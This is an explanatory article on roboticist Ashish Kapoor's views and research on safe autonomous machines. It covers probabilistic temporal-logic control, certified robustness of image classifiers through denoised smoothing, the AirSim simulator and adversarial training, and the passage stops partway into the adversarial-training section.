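# Ashish Kapoor on robustness guarantees and safe autonomous systems

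## Kapoor's career and views on safe machines

Ashish Kapoor is a computer scientist and pilot who works on drones, robots and other machines that act in the physical world. He spent seventeen years at Microsoft, where he led research on autonomous systems and created AirSim, an open-source simulator for drones and cars. He now runs General Robotics, a company that sells software for industrial robots. Much of his research deals with the risk that mistakes in the software these machines use to perceive their surroundings can hurt someone, whether in the air or on a factory floor. Kapoor and his co-authors have proved mathematical guarantees, tested machines in simulation and by experiment, and had people review what a large AI model proposes before a robot acts on it. He has also argued that a human must answer for every failure.

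### Career

Kapoor grew up in India and earned his first degree at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, according to his speaker biography in *GRID*, an Oregon State University seminar announcement. He finished a doctorate at the MIT Media Laboratory in 2006, according to a profile by the prize foundation XPRIZE. His subject was machine learning. At Microsoft Research he led the Aerial Informatics and Robotics group, which worked on flying robots, and his last role there was general manager of autonomous systems and robotics research, according to GeekWire's *General Robotics, led by Microsoft vets* (2026). In 2023 he founded Scaled Foundations with two colleagues from the same team, Sai Vemprala and Shuhang Chen. They renamed the company General Robotics in 2025.

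Kapoor got a private pilot's licence in 2009, later qualified as a commercial pilot and flight instructor, and built and test-flew his own aeroplane. Aviation is his model of how a dangerous technology becomes a safe one.

In July 2016 Kapoor chaired a one-day workshop at Microsoft that brought together people who prove programs correct and people who build perception and control for robots. The organisers' text, Microsoft Research's *Safe Autonomous Cyber Physical Systems Workshop 2016* (2016), calls for "a new level of safety". Its example is a robot that takes only actions that keep itself and its surroundings safe while still making progress on its task, which is harder than staying safe by never moving.

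### The basic concepts

The cameras on a small drone that inspects power lines produce raw numbers, and a *perception system* turns them into a description of the surroundings, such as a nearby pylon and a wire eight metres ahead. Planning software uses that description to choose a movement, the drone moves, and the cameras take a new picture from the new position. This cycle is the *perception-action loop*. It distinguishes a robot from a program that only labels photographs, because one wrong label changes where the drone goes and therefore what its cameras record next.

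The drone's designer also writes a *safety specification*, a precise statement of the conditions the drone must always meet, such as "stay at least two metres from any wire". Whether the drone can meet them depends on its perception system, which is now usually a neural network, a program that learns from examples. Such a network can be fooled by an *adversarial example*, an input that someone has altered slightly, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network gives a wrong answer. The network labels an image x correctly but mislabels x + δ, where the change δ is smaller than some bound ε.

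A *foundation model* is a large network trained on broad data that other people reuse as the starting point for many tasks. *GRID* (Vemprala, Chen and colleagues, 2023), which Kapoor co-wrote, explains that his company builds on such models.

### Perception that will fail

Kapoor explained his views on safety in two interviews for Microsoft's own podcast, on May 2, 2018 and November 27, 2019. (The second episode had another guest, the Microsoft executive Gurdeep Pall, and the advice in it to "lean in and go really fast" is Pall's.)

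On the Microsoft Research Podcast in 2018, Kapoor predicted that every robot, car or aircraft with AI on board will have a perception system and that "it's never going to be foolproof", because designers cannot model everything it will encounter in the outside world. Developers still face this problem. Google DeepMind designs its robot models to stop work when they detect a person in their operating area, but warns in *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* that the feature is "not a guaranteed safety-rated system".

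As a remedy, Kapoor proposed a machine that maintains an estimate of its own reliability. A flying robot would go fast while its view is clear and slow down in rain or haze to allow more time for computation. Its software would also simulate many situations that are plausible given its sensor data, then choose between an aggressive action and a safe one.

Slowing down when perception is uncertain is sensible, and people drive this way too. But it works only if the estimate of uncertainty is right. Haze is the easy case because the blur is visible. An adversarial example can fool a network even when the image is crisp, and the network can assign high confidence to the wrong answer. Some machines also can't slow down safely. A glider stalls if it slows too much, and Kapoor's group had flown an autonomous one, which had no engine and stayed aloft by finding rising air.

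By the time of the Microsoft Research Podcast (2019) he put the aim differently: "building policies that are optimal in the worst case". A policy is the rule by which a machine picks its next action. Ordinary machine learning looks for the policy π with the best average result over the situations w that the machine is likely to meet. A worst-case designer first draws up a set W of situations to guard against, and then picks the policy whose poorest result within W is as good as possible:

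max over π of ( min over w in W of R(π, w) ),

where R measures how well things went.

In an invented example, a drone can fly through a gap between two poles or take a detour that adds one minute. One gap in a thousand contains a wire that the camera will miss, and a crash is as bad as 500 lost minutes. Flying through the gap therefore loses half a minute on average, so a designer who cares about averages sends the drone through, while a worst-case designer who has included missed wires in W always chooses the detour.

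The usefulness of the guarantee then depends on what the designer includes in W. Leaving out too much means the guarantee doesn't cover what actually goes wrong, while including everything imaginable keeps the drone on the ground. Kapoor did not say in the interview how to decide what to include. His two statements are consistent if the machine's estimate of its own reliability sets the size of W, small in clear air and large in fog, though a bad estimate would then also undermine the guarantee. Research he co-authored specifies what a guarantee covers. Probabilistic Signal Temporal Logic (PrSTL) lets a designer attach a probability to each safety condition, and denoised smoothing yields a proof that an image's label stays the same under every change up to a stated size.

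### Aviation and regulation

Kapoor thinks the problem can be solved because aviation solved a similar one. In 2018 he said that flying was dangerous a hundred years ago, and that people had since developed the protocols and processes that matured it. He places AI today roughly where aviation was then. In 2019 he said that his field should study how engineers designed aeroplanes and spacecraft. He called the maiden flight of his own aeroplane probably "the scariest thing that I ever did", and said that taking it through certification and flight testing had given him a sense of what robust systems require. He had fitted it with electronics that could fly it autonomously while cruising. He said that if he could solve take-off and landing, it would be "a flying car that I would bet my life on".

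Magnus Egerstedt, a roboticist at the University of California, Irvine, uses the same phrase to the opposite effect in Mondaq's *Conversations with the industry*: "We're not ready to 'bet our lives' on AI systems". The two disagree less than this suggests, because Kapoor's bet was conditional on the two hardest phases of flight. He described airliner autopilots as "pretty much path following", with pilots in the cockpit to check that everything is set up correctly, so their good record is little evidence of how safe software is when it has to recognise a pedestrian.

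The analogy with aviation is also weaker here, because an engineer can list the ways a wing spar breaks and load one until it does, but nobody can list the ways a street scene might mislead a neural network. Kapoor pointed out another difference, that anyone can buy a drone and fly it close to people, trees and buildings. The history of aviation is therefore a good argument for using its methods, especially testing and certification, but a weaker argument for expecting the same results.

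Regulation helped make flying safe, and Kapoor wants it for AI, but he worried about it in both interviews. In 2018 he feared that lawmakers who did not understand the technology would react to some incident with a "knee-jerk" rule and stifle innovation. He wanted researchers to educate them so that laws could develop at the pace of the technology. In 2019 he feared that regulation was not evolving quickly enough. He said that anyone with some engineering skill could build an autonomous system from plans on the web, and that while good actors would follow the rules, many bad ones would not. He called this a tension "that I don't know how to resolve".

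Kapoor had already said in 2018 that the law might lag behind innovation, so his later view is not quite a switch from fearing too much regulation to fearing too little. He first expected clumsy rules to hold back honest builders, and later expected dishonest builders to escape the rules. Better-informed lawmakers would help with the first problem, but even a well-drafted, timely rule does not stop a builder who ignores it. Aviation has less of this second problem because an airliner is hard to build in secret.

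### A responsible human for every failure

The anonymous builder also poses a difficulty for Kapoor's best-known safety principle, which depends on finding the person responsible for a mistake. In the 2019 interview, he said his research group's perspective was that "every mistake needs to be traced to a responsible human", who can then correct it. The argument has four steps.

1. A human designer gives the machine a safety specification.
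2. The machine keeps to the specification in every situation that the specification covers.
3. A failure must therefore come from a situation that it did not cover.
4. Thinking of such situations was the designer's job, so the failure is the designer's fault.

Kapoor stated the designer's role and the conclusion about fault. He did not state the premise that the machine always follows its specification, but the argument depends on it.

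Suppose a drone flies into a wire. The designer had foreseen this danger and specified that the drone must never touch a wire. But the wire is thin, the sun is low, and the camera network detects only open sky. The planning software works correctly from that output and steers the drone into the wire. The drone violated its specification because its description of the world was wrong, and the rule as Kapoor put it doesn't identify who is responsible. It could be the engineers who trained the network, whoever collected too few pictures of wires against the sun, the manager who approved flights at dusk, or the pilot.

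One fix is to account for perception in the specification. The designer requires the drone to stay clear of wires with a probability of at least 0.999 on each flight, rather than requiring that it never touch one. PrSTL can express this kind of condition. Over ten thousand flights, the specification allows about ten collisions. If the team measured the camera's error rate honestly, responsibility for those collisions rests with the person who chose 0.999.

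Some philosophers doubt that anyone fits the role. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that people can fairly be held responsible for a machine only to the extent that they can predict and control it, and that the makers and operators of machines that learn lose that control. Madeleine Clare Elish described a more practical danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), which is that after an accident people tend to blame the operator closest to the event, who may have had little power to prevent it. She compares this operator to the crumple zone of a car, except that the operator protects the reputation of the technology rather than a driver. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected and the crew stalled the aircraft. This example is uncomfortable for someone who argues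 from aviation, because the trouble began with faulty sensing.

Kapoor's own premises provide a good reply to Matthias. If perception will never be foolproof, a designer who relies on a camera to avoid wires cannot claim to be surprised when it misses one. Anyone could foresee that the camera would miss some wires, even though nobody could predict which ones or when, and a human decided to fly with that known error rate.

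Elish's objection is harder to answer, because people applying a rule that always requires a responsible human will always find one. In its favour, Kapoor's version holds the designer responsible rather than the operator, and it requires somebody who can take corrective action. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), distinguish culpability from active responsibility, a forward-looking duty to steer a system away from harm. Kapoor's rule fails in the case of the missed wire if it means that some individual is always to blame, but it is sound, and fairly strict, as a demand for active responsibility. The company has to name the person before the first flight, and that person needs the authority to ground the drone and enough information to know when to do it.

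Kapoor applied the same principle to air traffic. In 2019 he said that human controllers will not cope with large numbers of drones and flying taxis, so machines must take over many of the decisions. He preferred the term "automated decision-making" to "autonomous" because some human should remain accountable. In his scheme, each vehicle broadcasts its position and intentions, and software on board every vehicle keeps it clear of the others. He compared the goal to the Shibuya crossing in Tokyo, where three or four hundred people cross at once without colliding. Such a scheme makes it harder to trace a mistake to one person. Two drones from different makers could each follow their own specification and still collide, and the only person left to hold accountable might be whoever wrote the protocol they share.

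### Statements since 2024

In recent years Kapoor has talked in public mostly about getting robots into use. In the GeekWire interview of September 2026, he discussed the cost of sending a team of experts to set up each customer's robots. In a statement that Accenture published when it invested in the company in April 2026, he said that the lack of a "unified intelligence infrastructure" was holding robotics back. According to the description of an undated ScaleApp Podcasts episode, *One Brain, Infinite Robots*, he said that he had spoken with 150 large enterprises that had each spent more than $100 million on robots, and that none had them in production.

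In these remarks, Kapoor neither retracts nor repeats what he said in 2018 and 2019. The company promises "rigorous safety standards" and an approach "built for safety-critical use" in *Scaled Foundations*, a profile on the website of its investor Khosla Ventures, but this is marketing, not a statement by Kapoor. His silence on worst-case policies and regulation is weak evidence either way, since an interview about setup times is unlikely to cover those subjects.

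Kapoor's products have changed more visibly than his stated views. The company's platform, GRID, now automates much of its own engineering, according to SiliconANGLE's *General Robotics' GRID platform engineers itself, cutting robot setup to hours* (2026). The software selects the skills for a task, assembles the models, runs the simulations that train and evaluate them, and uses failures in the field to determine what to change next. In 2019 Kapoor assumed that a human designer would specify and correct the system. As software does more of that work, a company has to decide more deliberately which of its people will be responsible for the result.

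## Mathematical guarantees for controllers and image classifiers

Kapoor has co-written two mathematical guarantees for machines that rely on learned models. The first, from 2015, covers controllers that steer drones or cars, and the second, from 2020, covers classifiers that label camera images. Each guarantee holds only under the conditions stated in its proof, so its practical value depends on how often those conditions hold in real use.

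### A controller that allows for doubt

Engineers already had a language, Signal Temporal Logic, for conditions that a machine must meet over time, such as "always stay below the ceiling" or "reach the landing pad within ten seconds". Each condition is an inequality that is either true or false. That suits a machine with an exact map, but a drone that has to learn the ceiling's position from its sensors has only an estimate. Sadigh and Kapoor (2015), in *Safe Control under Uncertainty*, a preprint that they published in 2016, introduced PrSTL, its probabilistic version, for this case. A PrSTL condition has the form

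P( λ_α(x) < 0 ) > 1 − ε.

Here x is the state of the drone, such as its position, and λ is a score that is negative when the drone is safe. The designer chooses ε, the acceptable risk. The uncertainty is in α, the parameters of a learned classifier that separates free space from obstacles. The classifier is Bayesian, so it produces a probability distribution over α instead of a single best guess, and updates it as new readings arrive. Earlier methods mostly treated uncertainty as a disturbance to the machine's motion, such as a gust of wind.

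A planner cannot easily work with that probability directly, so Sadigh and Kapoor assume that α follows a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ and covariance Σ, and that the score is the weighted sum αᵀx. The score is then Gaussian too, with mean μᵀx and standard deviation ‖Σ^½x‖. Write Φ(z) for the chance that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. The score is negative with probability Φ(−μᵀx / ‖Σ^½x‖), and requiring this to exceed 1 − ε gives

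μᵀx − Φ⁻¹(ε)‖Σ^½x‖ < 0.

(An intermediate line of the preprint drops a square root and divides by the variance. The final constraint is correct.)

For small ε, Φ⁻¹(ε) is negative, so the second term adds a safety margin that grows with the uncertainty. For example, when ε = 0.05, Φ⁻¹(ε) is about −1.645. If a position has a mean score of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, the left side is −2 + 1.645 ≈ −0.36, and the drone may go there. If the standard deviation is 1.5, the left side is about +0.47, and the drone may not go there, even though the mean score is the same.

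The controller plans a short stretch ahead, carries out one step, updates the distribution and plans again. Sadigh and Kapoor tested this in simulation. In one case, a quadrotor drone had to take off, travel and land under a ceiling whose position it had to learn, with ε = 0.05. Its early estimate put the ceiling too high, so the planned path passed through the actual ceiling. New readings corrected the estimate, and the drone landed safely. In another case, the drone could climb above a low threshold only if the controller calculated at least an 80% probability that the battery had enough power. The drone flew up to its target when the battery reading was exact, but stayed near the ground when the reading was very uncertain.

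In the driving example, a car turns right at a red light while another car approaches. The controller turned first when it treated the other car's speed as known, but waited for the other car to pass when it treated the speed as uncertain (ε = 0.2). These are individual runs rather than collision rates over many trials, so they mainly illustrate the method.

The ceiling case also shows the guarantee's main weakness, that it applies to the estimate rather than the ceiling itself. The first plan satisfied the constraint but would have caused a crash. The Gaussian assumption matters for the same reason. Sadigh and Kapoor argue that it is not too restrictive because standard methods can approximate many other distributions. But a Gaussian is a poor description of rare, large errors, such as those of a camera that works well for months and then misses a wire against the sun.

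The planning method has other limits. The controller replaces the drone's true equations of motion with a straight-line approximation around its current state. It also assumes that conditions hold beyond the end of its short plan, so it could steer the drone into a position with no safe way out. Each round of planning took up to two seconds on an ordinary processor, while a time step in the ceiling case lasted 0.03 seconds.

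The accepted risk also applies to each time step, not to the whole flight. If errors were independent, a 5% risk per step would give a 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64% chance of at least one violation in 20 steps, which last 0.6 seconds in the ceiling example. Real errors are not independent, because a classifier that misplaces the ceiling at one step will probably misplace it at the next, so the true figure could be as low as 5%. A designer can keep the total risk over 20 steps below 5% by allowing 0.25% at each. The multiplier then rises from 1.645 to 2.81, and the position that passed in the example above fails.

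### Probability and the worst case

Sadigh and Kapoor wrote that planning for the worst-case environment is "inapplicable and too conservative". By 2019 Kapoor was recommending policies that are optimal in the worst case. The two positions conflict if "worst case" means the worst thing that could physically happen, because a Gaussian distribution allows errors of any size and no plan is safe against all of them.

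They fit together better if the designer takes the worst case over probability distributions. *Risk-Bounded Temporal Logic Control of Continuous-Time Stochastic Systems* (Safaoui, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) requires the risk to stay below a limit η for every distribution with the given mean and covariance. The resulting constraint resembles Sadigh and Kapoor's, but it multiplies the standard deviation by √((1−η)/η). When η is 5%, the multiplier is 4.36 instead of 1.645. A position with a mean score of −2 then passes only if the standard deviation is below 0.46, whereas the Gaussian version allows up to 1.22.

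In terms of Kapoor's worst-case formula, the set W now contains distributions instead of situations. The designer no longer has to assume a bell curve, but needs a margin 2.65 times as wide. The reconciliation is only partial, because the method of Safaoui and colleagues works for linear systems and still needs the correct mean and covariance, which a confidently wrong classifier does not provide.

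More recent work often does without the model of the machine's motion that these methods need. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, point out that such models are often unavailable for complex systems with AI components, and that planning over long horizons takes a lot of computation. They instead use reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error from rewards, and design the rewards so that any policy with the maximum total reward satisfies the specification with probability 1. The guarantee doesn't cover policies with a lower total, so it depends on how well training went.

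### Denoised smoothing

PrSTL assumes the classifier's uncertainty estimate is correct, so an adversarial example can defeat it. Kapoor's later work deals with the classifier itself. In *Denoised Smoothing* (2020), Salman, Sun, Kapoor and two colleagues showed how to give an existing image classifier certified robustness without retraining it. The procedure has five steps.

1. Make many copies of the image and add fresh Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to each.
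2. Pass every copy through a denoiser, a network trained to remove this noise.
3. Let the unchanged classifier label every cleaned copy.
4. Take the most common label as the answer.
5. Compute the certified radius R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)), where pA is the probability that a noisy copy receives the winning label and pB is the probability for the runner-up.

Without the denoiser, this is randomized smoothing, for which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter proved the radius formula in 2019. The noisy copies of an image form a cloud, and the noisy copies of an altered image form an identical cloud centred a distance r away. Because the clouds overlap, the vote can change only so much between them. In the worst case, the winner's share falls from pA to Φ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − r/σ). *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) explains that this bound holds for any model architecture. The runner-up's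 share rises to at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(pB) + r/σ). The winner stays ahead as long as its lowest possible share exceeds the runner-up's highest, which rearranges to r < R.

With σ = 0.25, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, R is 0.125 × (1.28 + 1.28), or about 0.32. No alteration shorter than that can change the answer. The proof covers the whole pipeline of noise, denoiser and vote, not the original classifier. It guarantees that the answer stays the same, but not that it is correct. If the pipeline labels a wire as open sky, it will still do so after any alteration shorter than R.

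The denoiser is necessary because ordinary classifiers do badly on noisy images, which makes pA small and the radius close to zero. Salman and colleagues trained denoisers with either a reconstruction objective, which penalises the squared difference between the cleaned image and the original, or a stability objective, which penalises the denoiser when the classifier labels the two images differently. Denoisers trained for stability left strange artefacts in the images but usually gave better certificates.

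With white-box access, the researchers can see inside the classifier and calculate how each change to the denoiser affects the label, which makes training for stability straightforward. With black-box access, they can only send images and receive labels, so they trained the denoiser on substitute classifiers and found that it also worked with the hidden one.

They measured certified accuracy, the share of test images that the system labels correctly and with a certified radius above a given size. For ResNet-50, a standard network, tested on ImageNet photographs at radius 0.5, certified accuracy was 4% without a denoiser, 31% with a denoiser and black-box access, and 33% with a denoiser and white-box access. In these 2020 results, a classifier trained on noisy images from the start with Cohen's method reached 52%, about 20 percentage points more than the unchanged classifier with a denoiser.

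The team also applied its denoisers to four commercial vision services, from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, whose models are not public. They used 100 ImageNet images and, to save money, only 100 noisy copies of each. Both kinds of denoiser did better than smoothing alone on all four services.

Using only 100 copies limits the radius. The true pA is unknown, so the method uses a cautious lower bound. Suppose all 100 copies agree. If the true probability were p, this would happen with probability p¹⁰⁰. With an allowed error of 0.001, the lower bound is the p that solves p¹⁰⁰ = 0.001, which is 0.933. The runner-up's probability is at most 1 − pA, so the radius simplifies to σΦ⁻¹(pA), the one-sided form that *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) also uses. With σ = 0.25, the largest possible radius for any image is 0.25 × 1.50, or about 0.375. If all copies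 agreed, the radius would be about 0.62 with 1,000 copies and about 0.80 with 10,000.

### Better denoisers and faster certificates

Two years later, a better denoiser removed most of the disadvantage. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues used an existing diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise, as the denoiser. They paired it with an existing classifier and retrained neither model. Certified accuracy on ImageNet rose to 71.1% at radius 0.5 and 54.3% at radius 1.0.

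They ran the diffusion model once per copy instead of in its usual many small steps. The usual process yields sharper pictures but adds details that were not in the original, sometimes ones that belong to a different object. A single pass gives a blurrier but more faithful image. Even a single pass fails more often at high noise levels, and at radius 3 the method did worse than the best specially trained classifiers.

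Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, traced the remaining losses to errors in the denoiser's estimate of the noise. The cleaned image equals the original plus σ times that error, so the classifier receives images unlike the ones it was trained on. They searched for noise that produces especially misleading images and trained the classifier on those images. This gave certified accuracy of 74% at radius 0.5, 64% at 1.0 and 29% at 3.0. They tested only 100 ImageNet images, so the 64% could be off by nine points either way. Training the classifier also gives up the main attraction of the 2020 method, which left the classifier unchanged.

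An alternative to randomized smoothing uses no noise. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds networks whose output provably cannot change faster than their input. The size of the top label's lead over the others then determines a radius within which the prediction is guaranteed not to change, with no voting and no chance of statistical error. The largest model, with two billion parameters, certified 22.4% of ImageNet images at radius 1.0.

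| Method | Classifier unchanged? | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salman and colleagues, black-box | yes | 31% | 12% | – |
| Salman and colleagues, white-box | yes | 33% | 14% | – |
| Carlini and colleagues | yes | 71.1% | 54.3% | 13.1% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | no | 74% | 64% | 29% |
| Hu and colleagues, no noise | no | – | 22.4% | – |

The rows use different classifiers and test images, so small gaps between them mean little.

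Computing time is a bigger obstacle for robots than accuracy. On CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-pixel-wide thumbnails, the pipeline of Carlini and colleagues processed 825 copies a second on a data-centre chip and used 100,000 copies per certificate, so certifying one thumbnail took about two minutes. A radius computed for every camera frame could serve as the self-assessment that Kapoor wanted from machines in 2018, but the pipeline is too slow for that.

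Several groups have reduced the computation needed for certification. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) trained one network to serve as both denoiser and classifier. It beat diffusion-based methods on ImageNet by 5.3% on average and reduced inference computation by a factor of 85. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a calculation on a simplified local copy of the network, and certifies nearly ten times faster than ordinary smoothing. The method in *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) runs 9 to 12 times faster than the diffusion pipelines, though those pipelines remain more accurate on ImageNet.

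### Fog, glare and new viewpoints

All these radii are straight-line (L2) distances between images, and few of the changes a drone encounters outdoors are small by that measure. An ImageNet picture at the usual size has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 numbers between 0 and 1. Raising each by 0.01, a change in brightness a person would hardly notice, moves the picture by 0.01 × √150,528, or about 3.9. That exceeds the largest radius in the table, and fog or glare moves a picture much further.

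This objection is correct, and it means the certificates mainly cover deliberate tampering with a digital image. Such tampering is a real risk for an online vision service, the application Salman and colleagues had in mind. It is a smaller part of the risk for a drone, because an attacker would more likely put a sticker on a sign than edit the camera's output.

*TSS* (2020), short for transformation-specific smoothing, adds random noise to the setting of a transformation, such as the brightness level, instead of to the pixels. To certify brightness, the system classifies copies of an image at many random brightness levels, takes the majority answer, and derives a range of levels over which that answer cannot change. Rotation and scaling are harder to certify because a computer has to fill in pixel values between the original ones, and the proof must allow for the errors this causes.

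*GSmooth* (2022) extends such certificates to defocus blur, zoom blur and pixelation, with lower certified accuracy than for simpler changes. *General Lipschitz* (2023) covers combinations such as contrast with translation, and reports certified accuracy of roughly two thirds for brightness shifts of up to 0.4 in either direction. On an ImageNet-sized picture with values from 0 to 1, a shift of 0.4 is an L2 distance of about 155, far larger than can be certified by adding pixel noise. *COMMIT* (2025), by Zijian Huang and colleagues, applies the approach to systems that combine several sensors.

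These methods need a formula that computes the changed picture from the original and a few settings. Such formulas exist for brightness and blur. Fog is harder because it thickens with distance, and a single photograph does not record how far away each object is. A change of viewpoint is even harder. Moving the camera a metre to the left reveals surfaces that were hidden in the first picture, and no formula applied to that picture can recover them. A certificate for such changes would need a model of the scene and could be no more reliable than that model.

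## Robustness shown by experiment: simulation, transfer and designed objects

A simulator models the whole scene, so it can compute what a drone's camera would record from a metre to the left. Engineers can use it to test the fog and new viewpoints that certificates do not cover, but the results are measurements rather than proofs. If a drone completes 3,000 simulated flights, drawn at random from the conditions its designer programmed, without hitting a wire, the designer can be 95% confident that it would hit one on fewer than 1 in 1,000 such flights. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 flights without a collision is only about 5% (0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This bound applies only to the simulated conditions and does not guarantee the same rate in real flights.

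### How AirSim works

Microsoft released AirSim as open-source software in February 2017. In a Microsoft blog post that year, Kapoor and his colleague Shital Shah described it as a system for "testing the safety of artificial intelligence systems". *AirSim* (Shah, Dey and colleagues, 2017), a paper Kapoor co-wrote, explains how the simulator models a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers.

1. The flight controller, software that can also steer a real drone, takes in sensor readings and a target, such as a tilt angle, and sends a signal u to each motor.
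2. The vehicle model turns each signal into a force. A propeller's thrust is C·ρ·ω²·D⁴·u, where ρ is the density of the air, ω the propeller's top speed, D its diameter and C a constant for that type of propeller.
3. The physics engine adds gravity and drag, then computes the drone's next position, speed and orientation. It can do this 1,000 times a second.
4. The sensor models work out what each instrument would read in that state and add errors. The barometer's error, for example, drifts slowly over the course of a flight.
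5. Unreal Engine, a video-game engine, draws the camera images and detects collisions.

The new sensor readings go back to the flight controller, and the cycle repeats. A second computer can use the camera images to plan a route. It sends the same commands to AirSim as to a real drone, so a team can move its software between the simulator and the drone unchanged.

To check the simulator, the team sent identical commands to a real quadrotor and a simulated copy. Both flew a circle with a radius of 10 metres and a square with 5-metre sides. The team then measured the distance from each point on either track to the nearest point on the other. The largest of these distances, called the Hausdorff distance, was 1.47 metres for the circle and 0.65 metres for the square. That is close enough for developing software, but a drone that passes two metres from a wire in simulation could pass about half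 a metre from it in reality.

AirSim's simulated barometer and magnetometer behaved much like real ones, as did its accelerometer while the drone stood still. In flight, the variance of the real accelerometer's readings was 9.46 m²/s⁴, about 5,400 times the simulated figure of 0.00175. Shah and colleagues think motor vibration, which AirSim did not model, was the cause. The 2017 version also left out many camera flaws, the loss of GPS signal near obstacles, and the rising air that Kapoor's glider depended on.

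The AirSim experiments did not test whether a neural network responds to simulated images as it does to real photographs. This omission matters more than a one-metre error in the flight path for a machine whose main weakness is perception.

### Learning from simulated crashes

Kapoor's main argument for simulation is that machines need an enormous amount of practice. On the Microsoft Research Podcast in 2018, he said that a program learning Pac-Man by trial and error needs hundreds of millions of frames before it does anything reasonable. At 30 frames a second, 100 million frames take more than a month, and a real drone would crash repeatedly during that time. In a simulator, he said, mistakes waste only computing time. A thousand simulated drones flying at once could collect 100 million frames in under an hour.

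He added that the shortage of labelled data was holding machine learning back and that companies were paying people to label pictures by hand. A simulator can produce the labels automatically because it already stores the position of every object.

Kapoor is right about the cost of real-world practice, but a drone that flies well in simulation may still fly badly outdoors, a difference called the *reality gap*. Trial-and-error learning can widen this gap, because software that practises millions of times may come to depend on a detail that is true only in the simulator. For example, a controller trained on AirSim's steady accelerometer would get far noisier readings in real flight.

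Engineers usually address the gap between simulation and reality by varying the simulated conditions, a technique called domain randomization. AirSim's users can change the time of day, the amount of rain or snow, and the textures of objects. Software that works under all these conditions cannot depend on a detail that differs between them, so it may also work in the real world. But engineers can only vary what they have modelled. If the simulator leaves out a vibration, varying the rain will not prepare the software for it.

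Kapoor's own team had doubts about domain randomization by 2020. In *Unadversarial examples*, a Microsoft blog post about their research, they wrote that it and similar methods "don't typically generalize well" to unfamiliar data.

Another approach is to train perception separately from the choice of actions. Microsoft researchers did this for a drone that flew through square gates, according to VentureBeat's *Microsoft researchers train AI in simulation to control a real world drone*. They trained the perception part on several kinds of data so that it would ignore irrelevant details, then used the system to control a real drone. The real gates had a different colour and frame width from the simulated ones, and the camera was slightly different. This is good evidence that training in simulation can transfer to a real drone when its target is as simple as a square gate.

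In 2018, Kapoor called recreating reality in software a "seemingly-impossible task" for a small group, and gave this as a reason for making AirSim open source.

### Poachers, races and caves

On the Microsoft Research Podcast in 2019, Kapoor described how researchers at the University of Southern California used AirSim. They wanted drones to find poachers on the savannah at night, when a person appears as a warm spot a few pixels wide. Real images of such scenes are scarce, so the researchers generated training images in a simulated savannah. Kapoor gave no detection rates, so the example doesn't show how well this worked.

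Microsoft, Stanford University and the University of Zurich also organised Game of Drones, a contest at the 2019 NeurIPS machine learning conference. Competitors wrote software that raced drones through courses in AirSim. The software had to turn a camera feed into four control commands, avoid obstacles and outmanoeuvre an opponent. A simulated race compares programs fairly because everyone flies the same drone on the same course, but the ranking might change with real drones.

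Kapoor's group built several miles of simulated caves, with fog, wet surfaces and hidden objects, for Team Explorer, which was led by Carnegie Mellon University and Oregon State University. The team used the caves to test its software and collect training images. It later won a round of the Subterranean Challenge, a contest run by the US military research agency DARPA. Real robots searched underground for objects such as a backpack, a drill and a mock survivor, and the team that found the most won.

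Kapoor said that simulation helped Team Explorer check its methods and gather data. Gurdeep Pall, the other guest on the podcast, made a stronger and less believable claim, that the team's win "completely established" the thesis that a robot's brain built in simulation can far outperform anything else in the real world. That is too strong, because the team also had its own robots, engineers and field experience, and rival teams may have used simulators as well. Isolating AirSim's contribution would require training the same perception system with and without the simulated images and sending the same robots through the same cave both times.

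### AirSim after Microsoft

Microsoft retired the open-source AirSim after about five years, when it launched a commercial successor, Project AirSim. The old code is still available but will get no more updates, according to Microsoft Research's *Aerial Informatics and Robotics Platform*. Microsoft later discontinued the successor too, and former AirSim engineers took it over. Their company now offers it as open-source software, according to IAMAI Simulations' *Project AirSim*.

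As of 2026, the original AirSim is well known but no longer updated, while its successor, Project AirSim, is still in development. The original had 17,481 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub by September 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, nearly twice the 9,000 that Pall mentioned in 2019. *UAVs Meet LLMs* (2025), a survey of drones and language models, still presents it as a research tool. Project AirSim offers plug-ins for both older and newer versions of Unreal Engine. On April 29, 2026, the owner of one community copy of the original, OpenSourceVideoGames' *AirSim*, closed it and directed users to Project AirSim. Kapoor's company has its own simulator, AirGen.

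The 2017 flight comparison applies only to the version of AirSim tested. Using a successor as evidence of safety requires repeating the comparison, preferably with a test of the camera images.

### Adversarial training and transfer

Drone builders rarely have enough labelled pictures to train a network from scratch, so they usually adapt one already trained on ImageNet, a method called transfer learning. Researchers had found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy tend to transfer better. But Salman, Ilyas, Kapoor and colleagues (2020) found in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* that a less accurate network can be the better starting point if it was trained to resist adversarial examples.

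Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to reduce its average loss L, a number that is high when the network is wrong. *Adversarial training* reduces the loss on altered images instead:

min over θ of the average of ( max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ).

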